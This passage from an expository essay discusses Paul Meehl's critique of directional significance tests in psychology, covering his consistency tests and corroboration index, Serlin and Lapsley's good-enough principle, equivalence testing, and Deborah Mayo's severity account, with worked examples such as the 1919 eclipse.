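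A theory might predict the rank order of several groups. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, so a worthless theory would predict the right order by chance about 4% of the time, however large the study. The theory might also predict the order of the differences between neighbouring groups, for example that the largest gap will be between the second and third. The three gaps can be ranked in six ways, so the chance of getting both orders right falls to roughly 1 in 144. These figures assume that nothing else favours the predicted order. We would expect from common sense alone that vocabulary increases from the youngest of four age groups to the oldest, so predicting that order correctly would give a theory little support.

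A theory might also predict the *shape of a curve*, such as a graph with three peaks, each higher than the one before, with the first two closer together than the last two. Meehl's historical example was Wien's law, which concerns the radiation from a hot cavity. Before quantum theory, physicists could not derive a formula for how the energy varies with wavelength. But the law implied that if they rescaled their measurements in a particular way, the results for every temperature would fall on a single curve. They plotted the points and saw that they did.

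Some theories can predict one number from another. Meehl (1992), in *Cliometric Metatheory*, considered this almost as severe a test as predicting a value from theory alone. The gene theory, for example, does not imply how often a psychological sign will appear in any group, but once researchers have measured its frequency in one set of relatives, the theory may imply its frequency in another. A theory of learning might not specify a rate of improvement, but still require the rate estimated in one experiment to roughly match the rate in a different experiment.

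Thomas Bouchard, one of Meehl's colleagues at Minnesota, read a draft of the 1978 article and objected that Meehl demanded risky predictions from others while admiring Freud. Meehl replied that he thought Freud's theory could be refuted, and was betting that much of it would survive once adequate tests existed. He also said that evidence without measurements can be far more convincing than a statistically significant difference, and cited the trial of Bruno Hauptmann for kidnapping the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby. Almost none of the evidence was quantitative, but Meehl had no reasonable doubt that Hauptmann was guilty.

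The trial supports Meehl's general point better than it supports his bet. Hauptmann had some of the ransom money, which would have been an extraordinary coincidence if he had nothing to do with the crime. A dream is comparable evidence for a psychoanalyst's interpretation only if the dream would probably have been different had the interpretation been wrong. Meehl admitted that his confidence in Freud might be "a terribly irrational leap of faith".

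### Several routes to one number

Meehl mainly recommended estimating the same theoretical quantity in two or more ways and checking that the answers roughly agree. His model was Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole, which is a standard amount of a substance. Scientists had about a dozen independent ways to estimate it, and all gave similar answers. If molecules did not exist, the answers would have no reason to agree. Meehl remarked that he had never seen a physicist do a significance test on estimates like these.

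He called checks of this kind *consistency tests* and developed them for a problem in his schizophrenia research. He wanted to know whether people with the personality he attributed to the gene were a distinct group, and how many psychiatric patients belonged to it. He had only imperfect signs of membership to work with, because there was no definitive test.

His method used three signs at a time and assumed that they were almost unrelated among members of the group, and also among non-members. In a mixed population the signs are still related, because members tend to score higher than non-members on all three. The relation between two signs is strongest where members and non-members are present in equal numbers. The researcher therefore sorts people by their score on one sign and looks for the score at which the other two are most strongly related. The researcher can then calculate the size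 of the group, the average scores of members and non-members, and other quantities.

These calculations produce numbers even if the assumptions are wrong, so Meehl needed a way to detect bad results. One consistency test uses the covariance of two signs, a measure of how much they vary together. If *P* is the estimated proportion of people in the group, and Δy and Δz are the estimated differences between members' and non-members' averages on the two signs, then:

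covariance of the two signs = P × (1 − P) × Δy × Δz

If half of the patients belong to the group, and members average 4 points more on each sign, the covariance should be ½ × ½ × 4 × 4 = 4. The researcher can also calculate the covariance directly from the patients' scores. If the answer is 7, something has gone wrong. Meehl decided how large a discrepancy he would tolerate, rather than asking whether it was statistically significant, because he knew that his assumptions were only approximately true.

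Meehl and his former student Robert Golden tried four such tests on 600 computer-generated samples, each containing between 400 and 1,000 imaginary patients. Because they had created the patients, they knew the correct answers. They called a sample accurate if its estimates of all seven quantities were close enough to the true values. The estimate of the group's size, for example, had to be within 10 percentage points.

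| | Passed all four consistency tests | Failed at least one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven estimates accurate | 336 | 36 | 372 |
| At least one estimate inaccurate | 0 | 228 | 228 |

A researcher who trusted the method without checking its results would have been misled about at least one quantity in 38% of the samples. The consistency tests flagged all 228 of those samples. They also wrongly flagged 36 accurate ones, so they classified 94% of the samples correctly. Fifteen of the false alarms came from a single set of 25 samples in which the averages of the two groups were quite close.

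These results are good, but the conditions were favourable because every imaginary population consisted of two groups with normally distributed scores. The tests still made no mistakes in one set of 25 samples where the groups had the same average and there was nothing to find. Meehl and Golden had also tried the method on real data for which they knew the answer, using three femininity scales from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire, to sort people into two groups without using their recorded sex. Meehl found the results "most encouraging". Even a perfect set of consistency tests would show only that a group exists and how large it is, not that a gene is responsible.

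At the end of his article, Meehl wrote that he had derived these tests for a problem about distinct groups and did not know how to derive them for most questions in personality and social psychology. He feared that those fields might never have an impressive theory, in which case psychologists would do better to stick to modest generalisations. He disliked this conclusion but thought it "might just be true".

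### When a theory deserves rescue

Any theory that makes risky predictions will fail some of them, and its defenders can always blame an auxiliary assumption. After reading the review of his friend's theory, Meehl wondered whether it was close enough to the truth to be worth amending or whether psychologists should abandon it. *Appraising and Amending Theories* sets out how he thought they should decide.

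Meehl started from the work of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who had revised Popper's account of science. Lakatos distinguished a theory's *hard core*, the claims without which it would be a different theory, from a *protective belt* of less essential claims and auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, scientists defend the core by blaming something in the belt. They may question the instruments, the assumption that other things were equal, or even the observation itself.

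Meehl thought this was reasonable only if the theory already had "money in the bank", meaning a record of impressive successes. A theory earns such a record by predicting things that would otherwise be very unlikely. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, Meehl said such a success would be a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory had no truth in it. A near miss can also count. A theory that predicts 1.7 inches of rain on a particular day deserves some credit if 1.9 inches fall.

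The Bayesian example shows why a theory's record should matter. After a failure, the probability of the untried theory fell from .10 to .04, while that of the auxiliary assumptions hardly changed, falling from .60 to .57. If earlier successes had instead raised a theory's probability to .90, with the auxiliary assumptions again at .60, the same failure would lower the theory's probability only to .78 but that of the auxiliary assumptions to .13. It makes sense to look for the fault in the theory in the first case and in the auxiliary assumptions in the second.

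A theory's good record does not justify every excuse for a failed prediction. Meehl followed Lakatos in requiring that a change to the belt lead to new predictions, that these succeed when tested, and that the change fit the theory's central ideas. Suppose the psychological sign appears in fewer of the patients' siblings than the gene theory predicts. Meehl might suggest that the carriers were too withdrawn to take part. This implies that the sign will be more common among those who first refused, which a researcher could check by persuading some of them to cooperate. If it is more common, researchers have learned something from the failure. If it is not, and Meehl then thinks of another excuse, the theory is in what Lakatos called a degenerating research programme.

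Meehl also warned against adjusting assumptions only where a prediction has failed. If withdrawn carriers avoid studies of siblings, they presumably avoid studies of parents too, so the theorist must explain why the prediction for parents succeeded. Beyond this, Meehl offered only "friendly advice", because he knew of no clear rules for deciding which part of the belt to blame.

Requiring a good record creates a problem for new theories, which have not had time to build one. Meehl accepted the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's point that every theory faces contrary evidence from the start, so scientists would reject them all if they dropped each one at its first failure. Scientists therefore need some patience with new theories. But most of the theories Meehl complained about had already been through dozens of studies. They still had little support, because correct directional predictions had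 added almost nothing to it.

### The corroboration index

To measure a theory's record, Meehl proposed a *corroboration index*. It depends on how much the theory's prediction ruled out and how close the prediction came to the result. Both are relative to the *Spielraum*, a German word for the range of values that seemed possible before the study. An error of 5 points is small for an IQ, which nearly always lies between 55 and 145, but enormous for a rating on a scale from 1 to 7. Meehl gave the formula as:

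C = (1 − I/S) × (1 − D/S)

*S* is the width of the range of possible values, and *I* is the width of the interval the theory allows. *D* is the distance from the observed value to the nearest edge of that interval, or zero if the value falls inside it. The first bracket is the theory's *intolerance* and the second is its *closeness*.

Correlations can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so *S* is 2. Suppose a theory predicts a correlation between .40 and .50, and a researcher observes .52. The interval is .10 wide, so the intolerance is 1 − .10/2, or .95. The prediction missed by .02, so the closeness is 1 − .02/2, or .99. The index is .95 × .99, or about .94.

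A theory that predicts only a correlation above zero allows half of the possible range. As Nalborczyk points out in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, it scores .50 if it is right and less if it is wrong. The theory that narrowly missed therefore scores much higher than the vague one that was correct, as Meehl intended. A significance test would count the near miss as a failure and the correct prediction as a success, whereas the index measures how much a theory risked and how close its prediction came.

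The formula has some odd consequences, however, when the range is so wide:

| Predicted correlation | Observed correlation | Intolerance | Closeness | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .40 to .50 | .52 | .95 | .99 | .94 |
| Exactly .45 | .00 | 1.00 | .78 | .78 |
| Above zero | .52 | .50 | 1.00 | .50 |
| Above zero | −.10 | .50 | .95 | .48 |

A theory that predicts a correlation of exactly .45 scores .78 even if there is no correlation, far more than a theory that correctly predicts only that the correlation is positive. It scores this high because an error of .45 is small compared with the full range of possible correlations, which is 2, although most psychologists would consider such an error huge.

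A more realistic range helps. Meehl wanted researchers to base the range on what they already knew, including earlier studies and common sense. If they knew that correlations in their field were always between 0 and .60, the theory that predicted .45 when the observed correlation was zero would score only .25. The narrow miss would still score .81. Predicting only a correlation above zero would score nothing, because that prediction allows every value in the range. This fits Meehl's complaint about directional predictions, but a theory's score can depend heavily on a range that researchers have to choose.

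Meehl summarised a theory's record by averaging the index over all the studies. This average is not much use for directional predictions, because failures barely lower it. If Fisbee's theory made seven correct directional predictions and the other three studies each found a correlation of −.10, its average would be .49, compared with .50 for ten correct predictions. Yet Meehl had insisted that three failures should count against a theory far more than seven successes count in its favour. He recognised that judging theories by their nearness to the truth "destroys the beautiful simplicity" of refutation by *modus tollens*.

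Meehl called the index crude and said it was surely not the best possible. He also thought that nobody could settle its value by reasoning alone, and suggested a way to test it. Researchers would choose past theories whose fate is now clear, such as those that textbooks have presented as established fact for 50 years and the rival theories that scientists rejected. They would then calculate each theory's index as it stood when scientists had done half of the relevant experiments, and see whether it predicted which theories scientists would come to accept.

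## Defences of directional tests and the "good enough" range

Few psychological theories can make the precise predictions Meehl wanted, and several writers argued that theories didn't need to. Some disputed his 1967 argument that a worthless theory has about an even chance of passing a powerful directional test. Others accepted much of the argument but thought they could repair the test, mainly by asking whether a difference is large enough to matter instead of whether it is zero.

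### Keuth's objection

The German philosopher Herbert Keuth argued in 1973 that Meehl's 50% figure had no foundation, because a researcher who tests at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of accepting a false directional hypothesis. He also denied that a more powerful test is more lenient, since power only makes researchers more likely to accept hypotheses that are true.

Swoyer and Monson replied in *Theory Confirmation in Psychology* (1975) that Keuth had confused the theory with the statistical hypothesis. They imagined a psychologist who thinks that a substance in prunes alters pregnant women's hormones and makes them more likely to have boys. Mothers who drink a lot of prune juice might have a higher proportion of sons, but only because those who drink little are often constipated and pressure in the abdomen somehow affects reproduction. The 5% limit protects the psychologist from accepting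 a false statistical hypothesis, but not from taking a true one as support for a false theory.

That reply is correct, but Keuth also objected, more convincingly, that nobody can calculate the chance that a particular prediction will succeed without knowing how probable the hypothesis was beforehand, which nobody knows in psychology. Swoyer and Monson answered that Meehl was talking about long-run frequencies over many random pairings, not the probability of any one prediction. This is a good defence of the urns as a thought experiment, but it also means that one half is not an estimate for the theories psychologists test. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that each of Fisbee's seven successes had a 50% chance of happening anyway. Meehl's argument does not need the exact figure, because a success supports a theory only weakly whenever it was quite likely to happen without the theory, whether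 the chance was 40% or 70%.

Swoyer and Monson had also heard people seriously propose that psychologists avoid powerful studies. They rejected this as drastic. It would not have helped, because both correct and worthless theories fail when studies have low power.

### Random assignment

In *On the Alleged Falsity of the Null Hypothesis*, Oakes (1975) disputed the premise that the point null is almost always false. He accepted it for groups that exist before a study, such as anxious and calm people, but not for groups that a researcher forms at random before making one group anxious. Any initial gap between random groups is due to chance and tends to shrink as the groups grow. Oakes pointed out that all the survey evidence from Meehl and others concerned existing groups.

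His main counterexample was a trial of "performance contracting" in schools, which the US Office of Economic Opportunity ran in 1970–71. About 13,000 pupils received special teaching in reading and mathematics for two hours a day, and 10,000 others did not. The two groups' progress did not differ significantly. If the pupils' scores were independent of one another, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of only 0.04 standard deviations. But pupils taught together tend to have similar results, so the trial was less sensitive than this, perhaps much less. The result is evidence that the teaching had little effect, but it can't show that the effect was exactly zero.

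Oakes also cited a 1968 experiment by the psychologist Norman Slamecka on memory for lists of words. Giving people some of the words did not help them recall the rest, even when they received 29 words out of 30. Later experiments undermined this example by showing that such hints usually make people slightly *worse* at recalling the other words, so the null hypothesis was false in a direction few would have guessed.

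Meehl thought that almost anything an experimenter does will have some effect. Oakes replied that the colour of the experimenter's tie might affect one participant, but that the groups' averages would differ only if it affected many people in the same direction. Strictly, the averages would differ unless the individual effects cancelled out exactly, which is hardly more likely in an experiment than in a survey. Yet the difference might be too small to make a worthless theory much more likely to pass a test. If it were 0.01 standard deviations, a theory that guessed the direction at random would pass a test at the 5% level about 5% of the time with 500 people per group, and 7% with 5,000. Most researchers already assume roughly this error rate.

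Oakes was therefore right in practice about trivial treatments, even if the point null is never exactly true. But researchers seldom test theories with trivial treatments, and a strong treatment can produce a large difference for reasons unrelated to the theory.

### Theories that predict opposite directions

A directional prediction can be a demanding test when there is a serious reason to expect the opposite result. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Theories based on reward suggested that the students paid more would come to believe what they had said more strongly. Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*, that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs, implied the reverse. A student paid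 $20 has a good excuse for lying, but one paid $1 can ease the discomfort by deciding that the tasks were not so dull. The students paid $1 did rate the tasks as more enjoyable. Each group had only 20 students, but the result was hard to reconcile with the reward theories, and Festinger did not need to predict the size of the difference.

Bayes' theorem shows how strongly a success of this kind supports a theory. Suppose two theories predict opposite directions, and the study is powerful enough that a true theory's prediction is certain to succeed. Suppose also that all other explanations, taken together, are equally likely to produce either direction.

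| | First theory | Rival theory | All other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many other explanations are plausible: before | .10 | .10 | .80 |
| After the first theory's prediction succeeds | .20 | 0 | .80 |
| Few other explanations are plausible: before | .45 | .45 | .10 |
| After the first theory's prediction succeeds | .90 | 0 | .10 |

In both cases the success eliminates the rival, but it makes the first theory probable only if the two theories were already the main candidates. When no particular theory predicted the opposite, a similar success raised a theory's probability from .10 to .18, so refuting one rival out of many adds little support.

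Psychologists often can't tell which of these cases they are in. In 1967 Daryl Bem proposed that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing their own behaviour. Someone who praised the tasks for $1 would conclude that the tasks were fairly enjoyable. Bem's explanation doesn't involve discomfort, but it implies an effect in the same direction as Festinger's. The experiment therefore counted against the reward theories without showing that dissonance was the right alternative.

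Another defence relies on the number of predictions rather than on rivals. In *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox*, Leventhal (1994) argued that directional predictions, not significance tests, caused the weak support Meehl complained of. He rejected every earlier solution except Lykken's idea of testing many directional predictions together, which the psychologist André Kukla had also defended. He added that the typical study is complex enough for a theory to make several directional predictions, and that researchers can test each one adequately. A theory deserves reasonable credit if all or most of these predictions are correct.

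Lykken's warning about independence applies especially to predictions within one study, though. A theory that predicts the order of three groups makes three directional predictions, one for each pair. A random guess at the order has a 1 in 6 chance of getting all three right, compared with 1 in 8 if the predictions were independent. They aren't independent because if the first group is ahead of the second and the second is ahead of the third, the first must also be ahead of the third.

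### The good-enough principle

In *Rationality in Psychological Research* (1985), Serlin and Lapsley proposed the *good-enough principle*, which replaces the point null with a range. The researcher chooses in advance the largest difference, Δ, that still counts as practically nothing. The null hypothesis is then that the true difference lies between −Δ and +Δ. A large sample no longer guarantees a significant result, because a trivial difference stays inside the range however precisely the researcher measures it.

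They thought physicists needed such a range too. No theory is exactly right, so a physicist who predicts a value of 2 and measures with perfect precision will always find some discrepancy. Without a range around the prediction, a perfect experiment would refute every physical theory, just as Meehl said it would reject every psychologist's null hypothesis, so researchers in either field would know the result beforehand.

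For directional predictions, Serlin and Lapsley required the researcher to state how large a difference in the predicted direction would be good enough. They conceded that a worthless theory could still guess the direction, and that with perfect precision it would pass half the time if the true difference was larger than the range. But it would never pass if the difference was smaller, so the range still made the test harder.

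They also denied that the problem was realistic, because psychologists deduce directions from their theories rather than choosing them at random. This defence is weak because a deduced prediction can still succeed for reasons unrelated to the theory, which is all Meehl's argument requires. The psychologist who expected patients with unconscious beliefs about birth to see frogs in inkblots had deduced his prediction, but it could succeed for reasons that had nothing to do with those beliefs.

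Serlin and Lapsley compared two theories about sport that each pick the winner half the time. The second also gets the winning margin right, so it explains more and is an advance on the first. But a psychologist who predicts only that a difference will exceed Δ is making a much less specific prediction, like saying that the winner will win by more than a trivial amount.

### Minimum-effect and equivalence tests

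Researchers now apply the principle through *minimum-effect tests*, which check whether a difference is larger than the range, and *equivalence tests*, which check whether it falls inside the range. Both require a *smallest effect size of interest*, which sets the edge of the range.

In the example of girls' and boys' IQ scores, a researcher might choose 0.2 standard deviations, or 3 points, as the minimum effect. With 100 girls and 100 boys, the researcher would need to observe a lead of about 6.5 points to conclude, in a minimum-effect test at the 5% level, that girls are more than 3 points ahead. The observed 5-point lead, which was comfortably significant in the ordinary test, would fail this one.

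That failure would not show that the difference is trivial. In the usual equivalence test, the researcher has to reject two hypotheses, that girls are at least 3 points ahead and that boys are, using a one-sided test for each. With 100 children in each group this is impossible, even if the two averages are identical, because chance could hide a true difference of 3 points. The test needs at least about 136 children in each group to succeed, and about 430 to have an 80% chance of success when there is no true difference. With 5,000 in each group, an observed gap of less than 2.5 points shows equivalence, a lead of more than 3.5 points passes the minimum-effect test, and a lead between those values is inconclusive.

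An equivalence test also improves on the usual way of testing an exact prediction. In the earlier comparison with physics, a theory that predicted a lead of exactly 0.3 standard deviations could survive with 50 children in each group even if boys scored slightly higher than girls. The theory survived unless there was enough evidence against it, so a poor study made it more likely to survive. Serlin and Lapsley reversed the burden of proof by making the null hypothesis that the prediction is wrong by more than Δ. If Δ is 0.2, no result from 50 children per group would support the prediction. With 5,000 per group, the observed lead would have to be between 0.13 and 0.47 to support it.

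In their worked example, a theory predicted an average of 10, with an allowance of half a standard deviation either way. A sample of 32 people averaged 9.8, and the test rejected the hypothesis that the true average was further from 10 than the theory allowed. The data were consistent with an error of up to 0.47 standard deviations, so the prediction only just passed. Half a standard deviation is also a generous allowance, equal to 7.5 points in each direction for IQ scores.

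There are several ways to choose the smallest effect of interest. Serlin and Lapsley suggested basing the range on the state of the art in a field, or on the error in its best experimental technique. Medical researchers often ask patients whether they feel better after treatment and look at how much scores changed among those who say "a little". Regulators generally require evidence that the body absorbs between 80% and 125% as much of a generic drug as of the original. A school might work out how large an improvement would justify the cost of a new reading programme.

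Researchers who repeat an earlier study can base the limit on its sample size. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn suggested in 2015 setting it at the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For a study with 50 people per group, this is about 0.3 standard deviations. If the new study shows that the true effect is smaller, the original study was too small to provide meaningful evidence of it, whatever its p-value. This is a sensible way to judge an original study, but it makes the limit depend on how many people the original researchers happened to recruit.

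### How wide the range must be

Meehl did not object to ranges in themselves. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, he noted that replacing a point with a range would get round Fisher's warning that researchers can never prove the null hypothesis. He also imagined a theorist who, when pressed, says that a correlation should be at least .35 and accepts that a lower one would count against the theory. He called it a "gross abuse" of the theory to test it with a study that has only a 60% chance of detecting a correlation of .35, and compared this to a chemist testing for acid with a jar of litmus papers, 40% of which give the wrong answer.

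In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, Meehl extended the idea of "good enough" from predictions to whole theories, calling a theory good enough if it was close enough to the truth to be worth amending. Serlin and Lapsley had complained that Meehl knew Lakatos's work but had not applied it to psychology, and he applied it at length in this article.

Meehl was much less impressed by the claim that background differences are too small to mislead anyone. He replied that this depends on their average size in each field, which nobody knew accurately, and that they were certainly not all tiny. He supposed, for example, that variables with no theoretical connection had an average correlation of .30. If a researcher splits people at the median on one variable, the upper half will average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean and the lower half 0.8 below. This gap of 1.6 standard deviations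 should produce a difference of 1.6 × .30, or 0.48, on the other variable. With 37 people in each half, which Meehl thought typical, a worthless theory would then have about a 1 in 3 chance of passing an ordinary test, which matches his figure. A minimum-effect test with a range of ±0.2 would cut this to about 1 in 6.

Larger samples remove even that advantage. The table shows the chance that a worthless theory passes the minimum-effect test, with the same range and a 5% significance level.

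| Background difference (standard deviations) | 50 people per group | 500 per group | 5,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | .01 | under .001 | nearly 0 |
| 0.2 | .03 | .03 | .03 |
| 0.3 | .06 | .24 | .50 |
| 0.48 | .20 | .50 | .50 |

If the background difference is 0.1, a worthless theory passes an ordinary directional test half the time with 5,000 people per group, but almost never passes the repaired test. If the difference is 0.48, it still passes the repaired test half the time, so the repair does not resolve Meehl's paradox.

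Passing the test is also much stronger evidence for a theory where background differences are small. With 500 people per group, a correct theory that implies a difference of 0.4 has about a 94% chance of passing. That is about 3,000 times a worthless theory's chance where background differences are 0.1, but less than twice its chance where they are 0.48.

Actual background differences vary within a field, so the repair may partly work. If these differences were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 2% of random directional predictions would pass in very large studies. The figure would be 16% with a standard deviation of 0.2 and 31% with 0.4.

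Widening the range to 0.5 would keep most worthless theories from passing, even where background differences are 0.48, but it would also keep any correct theory that implies a difference of 0.3 from passing. Swoyer and Monson had warned against valuing large differences for their own sake, since a theory that accurately predicts a very small difference is no worse than one that accurately predicts a large one. They thought large differences could give a theory more support only because fewer rival explanations can account for them. In their example, one group takes a stimulant and the other a placebo, and the investigators who meet the two groups dress differently. An investigator's bright chartreuse tie might make people a little anxious, but probably not very anxious, so a large difference in anxiety is more likely to come from the drug.

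This reasoning requires a range based on how large an effect other influences can produce, and the usual methods of choosing the smallest effect of interest don't provide one. A cheap reading programme may be well worth having even if it raises scores by only 0.1 standard deviations, while a difference of 0.4 between two religious denominations may be no evidence for any theory about religion. Patients can report how much improvement they notice, but they can't tell researchers how often an improvement of that size would occur if the theory behind the treatment were false.

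The "good enough" range is most promising in randomised experiments, where the groups do not differ systematically beforehand. A range of 0.2 is probably wide enough when the treatment is the colour of a tie. It may be too narrow for a treatment such as ten hours without food, which could change people's performance substantially without supporting the theory being tested.

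## Severe testing and continual model revision

Deborah Mayo and Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, both think Meehl was right to criticise how psychologists draw conclusions about theories from significance tests. Mayo would keep the tests but limit what researchers conclude from them, while Gelman would have researchers build statistical models, find where the models fail and improve them.

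### Weak and strong severity

Mayo begins *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) with a minimal requirement for evidence, which she calls *weak* severity. Data that agree with a claim are not evidence for it if the method was practically certain to produce agreement and had little chance of revealing a flaw. She calls a violation "bad evidence, no test". Her favourite example is a Texan who fires at the side of a barn, paints a bull's-eye around each cluster of holes and claims to be a marksman.

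Under the *strong* requirement, data count as evidence for a claim when they agree with it and the claim has passed a test that would very probably have gone worse for it if it were false. Mayo's example is her own weight. After a trip to Britain, three scales show that she has gained four or five pounds. The same scales correctly register three one-pound books, so she concludes that she really is heavier. If a scale were faulty, she would have noticed when she weighed the books or compared it with the other scales.

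Researchers can calculate severity in simple cases. Suppose again that 100 girls average 5 IQ points more than 100 boys. To assess the claim that girls in general are more than 2 points ahead, we assume they are exactly 2 points ahead and calculate how often a study of this size would show a lead smaller than 5. The result, 92%, is the severity with which the claim has passed.

| Claim about girls in general | Severity |
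|---|---|
| Ahead | .99 |
| More than 2 points ahead | .92 |
| More than 5 points ahead | .50 |
| More than 8 points ahead | .08 |

The same result is therefore strong evidence for a small lead and very poor evidence for a large one. The calculation also prevents researchers with large samples from mistaking a trivial difference for a substantial one. With 5,000 children in each group, a lead of half a point is just significant at the 5% level in a directional test, but the claim that girls are more than 1 point ahead has a severity of only .05. The good-enough principle prevents the same mistake, but it requires researchers to choose a range in advance.

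The .99 in the table is 1 minus the one-sided p-value, and it describes how well the study tested a claim about two averages. The subtraction looks like the one Meehl complained about, but Mayo does not make that mistake, because she does not treat the result as the probability that the claim, or any theory behind it, is true.

The formula has had a mixed reception. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019) collects reactions to the book. Brian Haig, a psychologist, welcomed the idea that some values inside a confidence interval have passed much better tests than others. Corey Yanofsky, a data scientist, noted that in Mayo's examples severity equals the probability a Bayesian would calculate after starting with no preference among the possible values. He also found that if researchers are allowed to stop a study early,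 severity can fail to settle on the true value however much information they gather.

### Improbable results and capable tests

Meehl wanted predictions that would probably fail without the theory, and Mayo wants tests that would probably expose a false claim. The two standards often agree, but Mayo's applies to everything the researcher did to obtain the result, including choosing the hypothesis. The Texas sharpshooter could correctly calculate that random shots would almost never hit so many bull's-eyes, but the calculation is worthless because he painted the bull's-eyes after shooting.

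The philosopher C. S. Peirce exposed a similar mistake in the nineteenth century. A Dr Playfair had noticed that the densities of three forms of carbon were all roots of 12, carbon's atomic weight, and thought he had found a general law. But in half the cases he had to adjust the formula to make it fit. Peirce paired the densities of some elements with the atomic weights of others, so that any agreement had to be accidental, and found about as many matches as Playfair had.

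Meehl's standard leads to the same conclusion if we ask how probable it was that Playfair would find *some* formula that fitted. The two standards differ more clearly over precision. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, object that Mayo's account gives a theory no credit for making a specific prediction. "Girls are ahead" can pass with a severity of .99 even though it rules out only half the possibilities.

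An imaginary trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder illustrates the value of a specific prediction. The vague hypothesis is that treatment A helps fewer than half of patients and treatment B more than half. The specific one is that A helps 20–30% and B 70–80%. The Bayes factor compares each hypothesis with a model that allows any pair of success rates, by measuring how many times more probable the data are under the hypothesis than under the model. In the trial, A helps 25% of patients and B helps 75%, which is consistent with both hypotheses.

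| Patients per treatment | Bayes factor for the vague hypothesis | Bayes factor for the specific hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 16.5 |

Data from eight patients support the specific hypothesis more strongly than data from forty support the vague one. More patients would add little support for the vague hypothesis, because it covers a quarter of the possibilities and so its Bayes factor can never exceed 4. The specific hypothesis covers a hundredth, so its Bayes factor could approach 100. This is Meehl's complaint about directional predictions, expressed in Bayesian terms, and severity does not capture it.

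Van Dongen and colleagues also make a less convincing objection. In one of Mayo's examples, a sample of the water discharged after an accident at a water plant averages 152°F, and the claim that the true average exceeds a dangerous 153°F has a severity of only .16. They point out that the severity would be the same if the water were normally at 100°F, in which case the plant would obviously need to act. But the claim that the water was far above normal would then have passed with a severity of nearly 1, which would be reason enough to act.

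In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), Mayo also argued that a good test does not require a *novel* prediction (one that researchers did not already know to be true) and that some novel predictions test a theory poorly. Mercury's orbit, for example, was strong evidence for Einstein's theory even though astronomers had known for decades that the orbit did not quite fit Newton's.

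### The 1919 eclipse

Popper also took his model of a risky prediction from Einstein. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, starlight grazing the sun should bend by 1.75 seconds of arc, about a two-thousandth of a degree. Newton's law implies 0.87 seconds if light has mass. Stars near the sun are visible only during a total eclipse, so British expeditions photographed them on 29 May 1919 from Sobral in Brazil and from Principe, an island off West Africa. The astronomers compared these photographs with others taken at night, when the sun was elsewhere in the sky, to estimate how much light bends at the sun's edge.

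| | Estimated bending (seconds of arc) | Standard error | Compared with Newton's 0.87 | Compared with Einstein's 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral | 1.98 | 0.18 | 6.2 standard errors above | 1.3 standard errors above |
| Principe | 1.61 | 0.45 | 1.6 standard errors above | 0.3 standard errors below |

Popper admired the prediction because general relativity would have been "simply refuted" if the effect had been definitely absent. In *Statistical Tests and Scientific Inference* (2018), a later part of her book, Mayo replies that a failure to find the effect in 1919 would not have refuted the theory. Astronomers would have rightly blamed the difficulty of measuring such a tiny shift. One telescope at Sobral went out of focus, and its plates were too blurred to give a decent estimate of the error. If all the plates had been like that, the expeditions' failure to find bending would not have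 shown that there was none.

Mayo thinks Meehl and many other followers of Popper overlook this. In a blog post, *Heads I win, tails you lose* (2015), she finds a "confusion of logic" in Meehl's worry that he was playing this game with his gene theory. A result can be good evidence for an effect even if its absence would not have been evidence against the effect, because the test may have had little chance of detecting it.

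Mayo is right that success and failure need not carry equal weight, but the Principe figures show that a failure would still have counted slightly against Einstein. Suppose the astronomers tested Newton's value at the 5% level against the alternative of greater bending. With a standard error of 0.45, they would have had a 62% chance of rejecting it if Einstein was right and a 5% chance if Newton was right. A rejection would therefore have favoured Einstein by about 12 to 1, and a failure to reject would have favoured Newton by about 2.5 to 1. A failure would have carried no weight only if the plates were too blurred to distinguish the two values at all.

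Her criticism is also a little unfair to Meehl. In the passage she quotes, he is stating a charge against himself, which he went on to reject. He was thinking of doubtful auxiliary assumptions, while her reason for rejecting it is that tests can be insensitive. In practice the two reasons overlap, because "the telescope is in focus" is an auxiliary assumption.

The measurements could show that starlight shifted by roughly the amount Einstein predicted, but not that the sun's gravity was responsible. Physicists loyal to Newton proposed other causes, and Oliver Lodge had announced beforehand that he would find one. Another scientist suggested that the corona, the sun's outer atmosphere, bent the light, but a corona dense enough to do so would have made passing comets explode. Each of the other proposed causes either was too weak to produce the shift or, if strong enough, would have had other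 effects that plainly did not occur.

The philosopher John Earman objected that nobody in 1919 could rule out theories of gravity no one had yet thought of that implied the same bending of light. Mayo agrees, and concludes that only the claim about the bending of light, and not general relativity as a whole, had passed a severe test. Meehl was more generous, since he would give a theory some credit for a success that would otherwise be a strange coincidence.

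### A severe test of the wrong claim

Mayo makes the same separation in psychology. A significance test can be good evidence for a statistical claim but no evidence for the theory behind it. In Lykken's example of patients who saw frogs in inkblots, the claim that seeing frogs is associated with having an eating disorder passes with a severity above .99. But squeamishness could produce the same association, so the study had almost no chance of showing that the theory about unconscious beliefs was false, even if it was.

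Mayo (2018) says in her discussion of Meehl that a significant result supports a research claim only if such results would be rare were the claim false. A well-run fertiliser trial, like the one with potash, meets this condition, but most psychological experiments don't. She therefore thinks Meehl was wrong to blame Fisher, who never allowed researchers to infer a theory from a single significant result. A larger sample makes a bad inference easier for someone who intends to make one, but this is not a flaw in the test.

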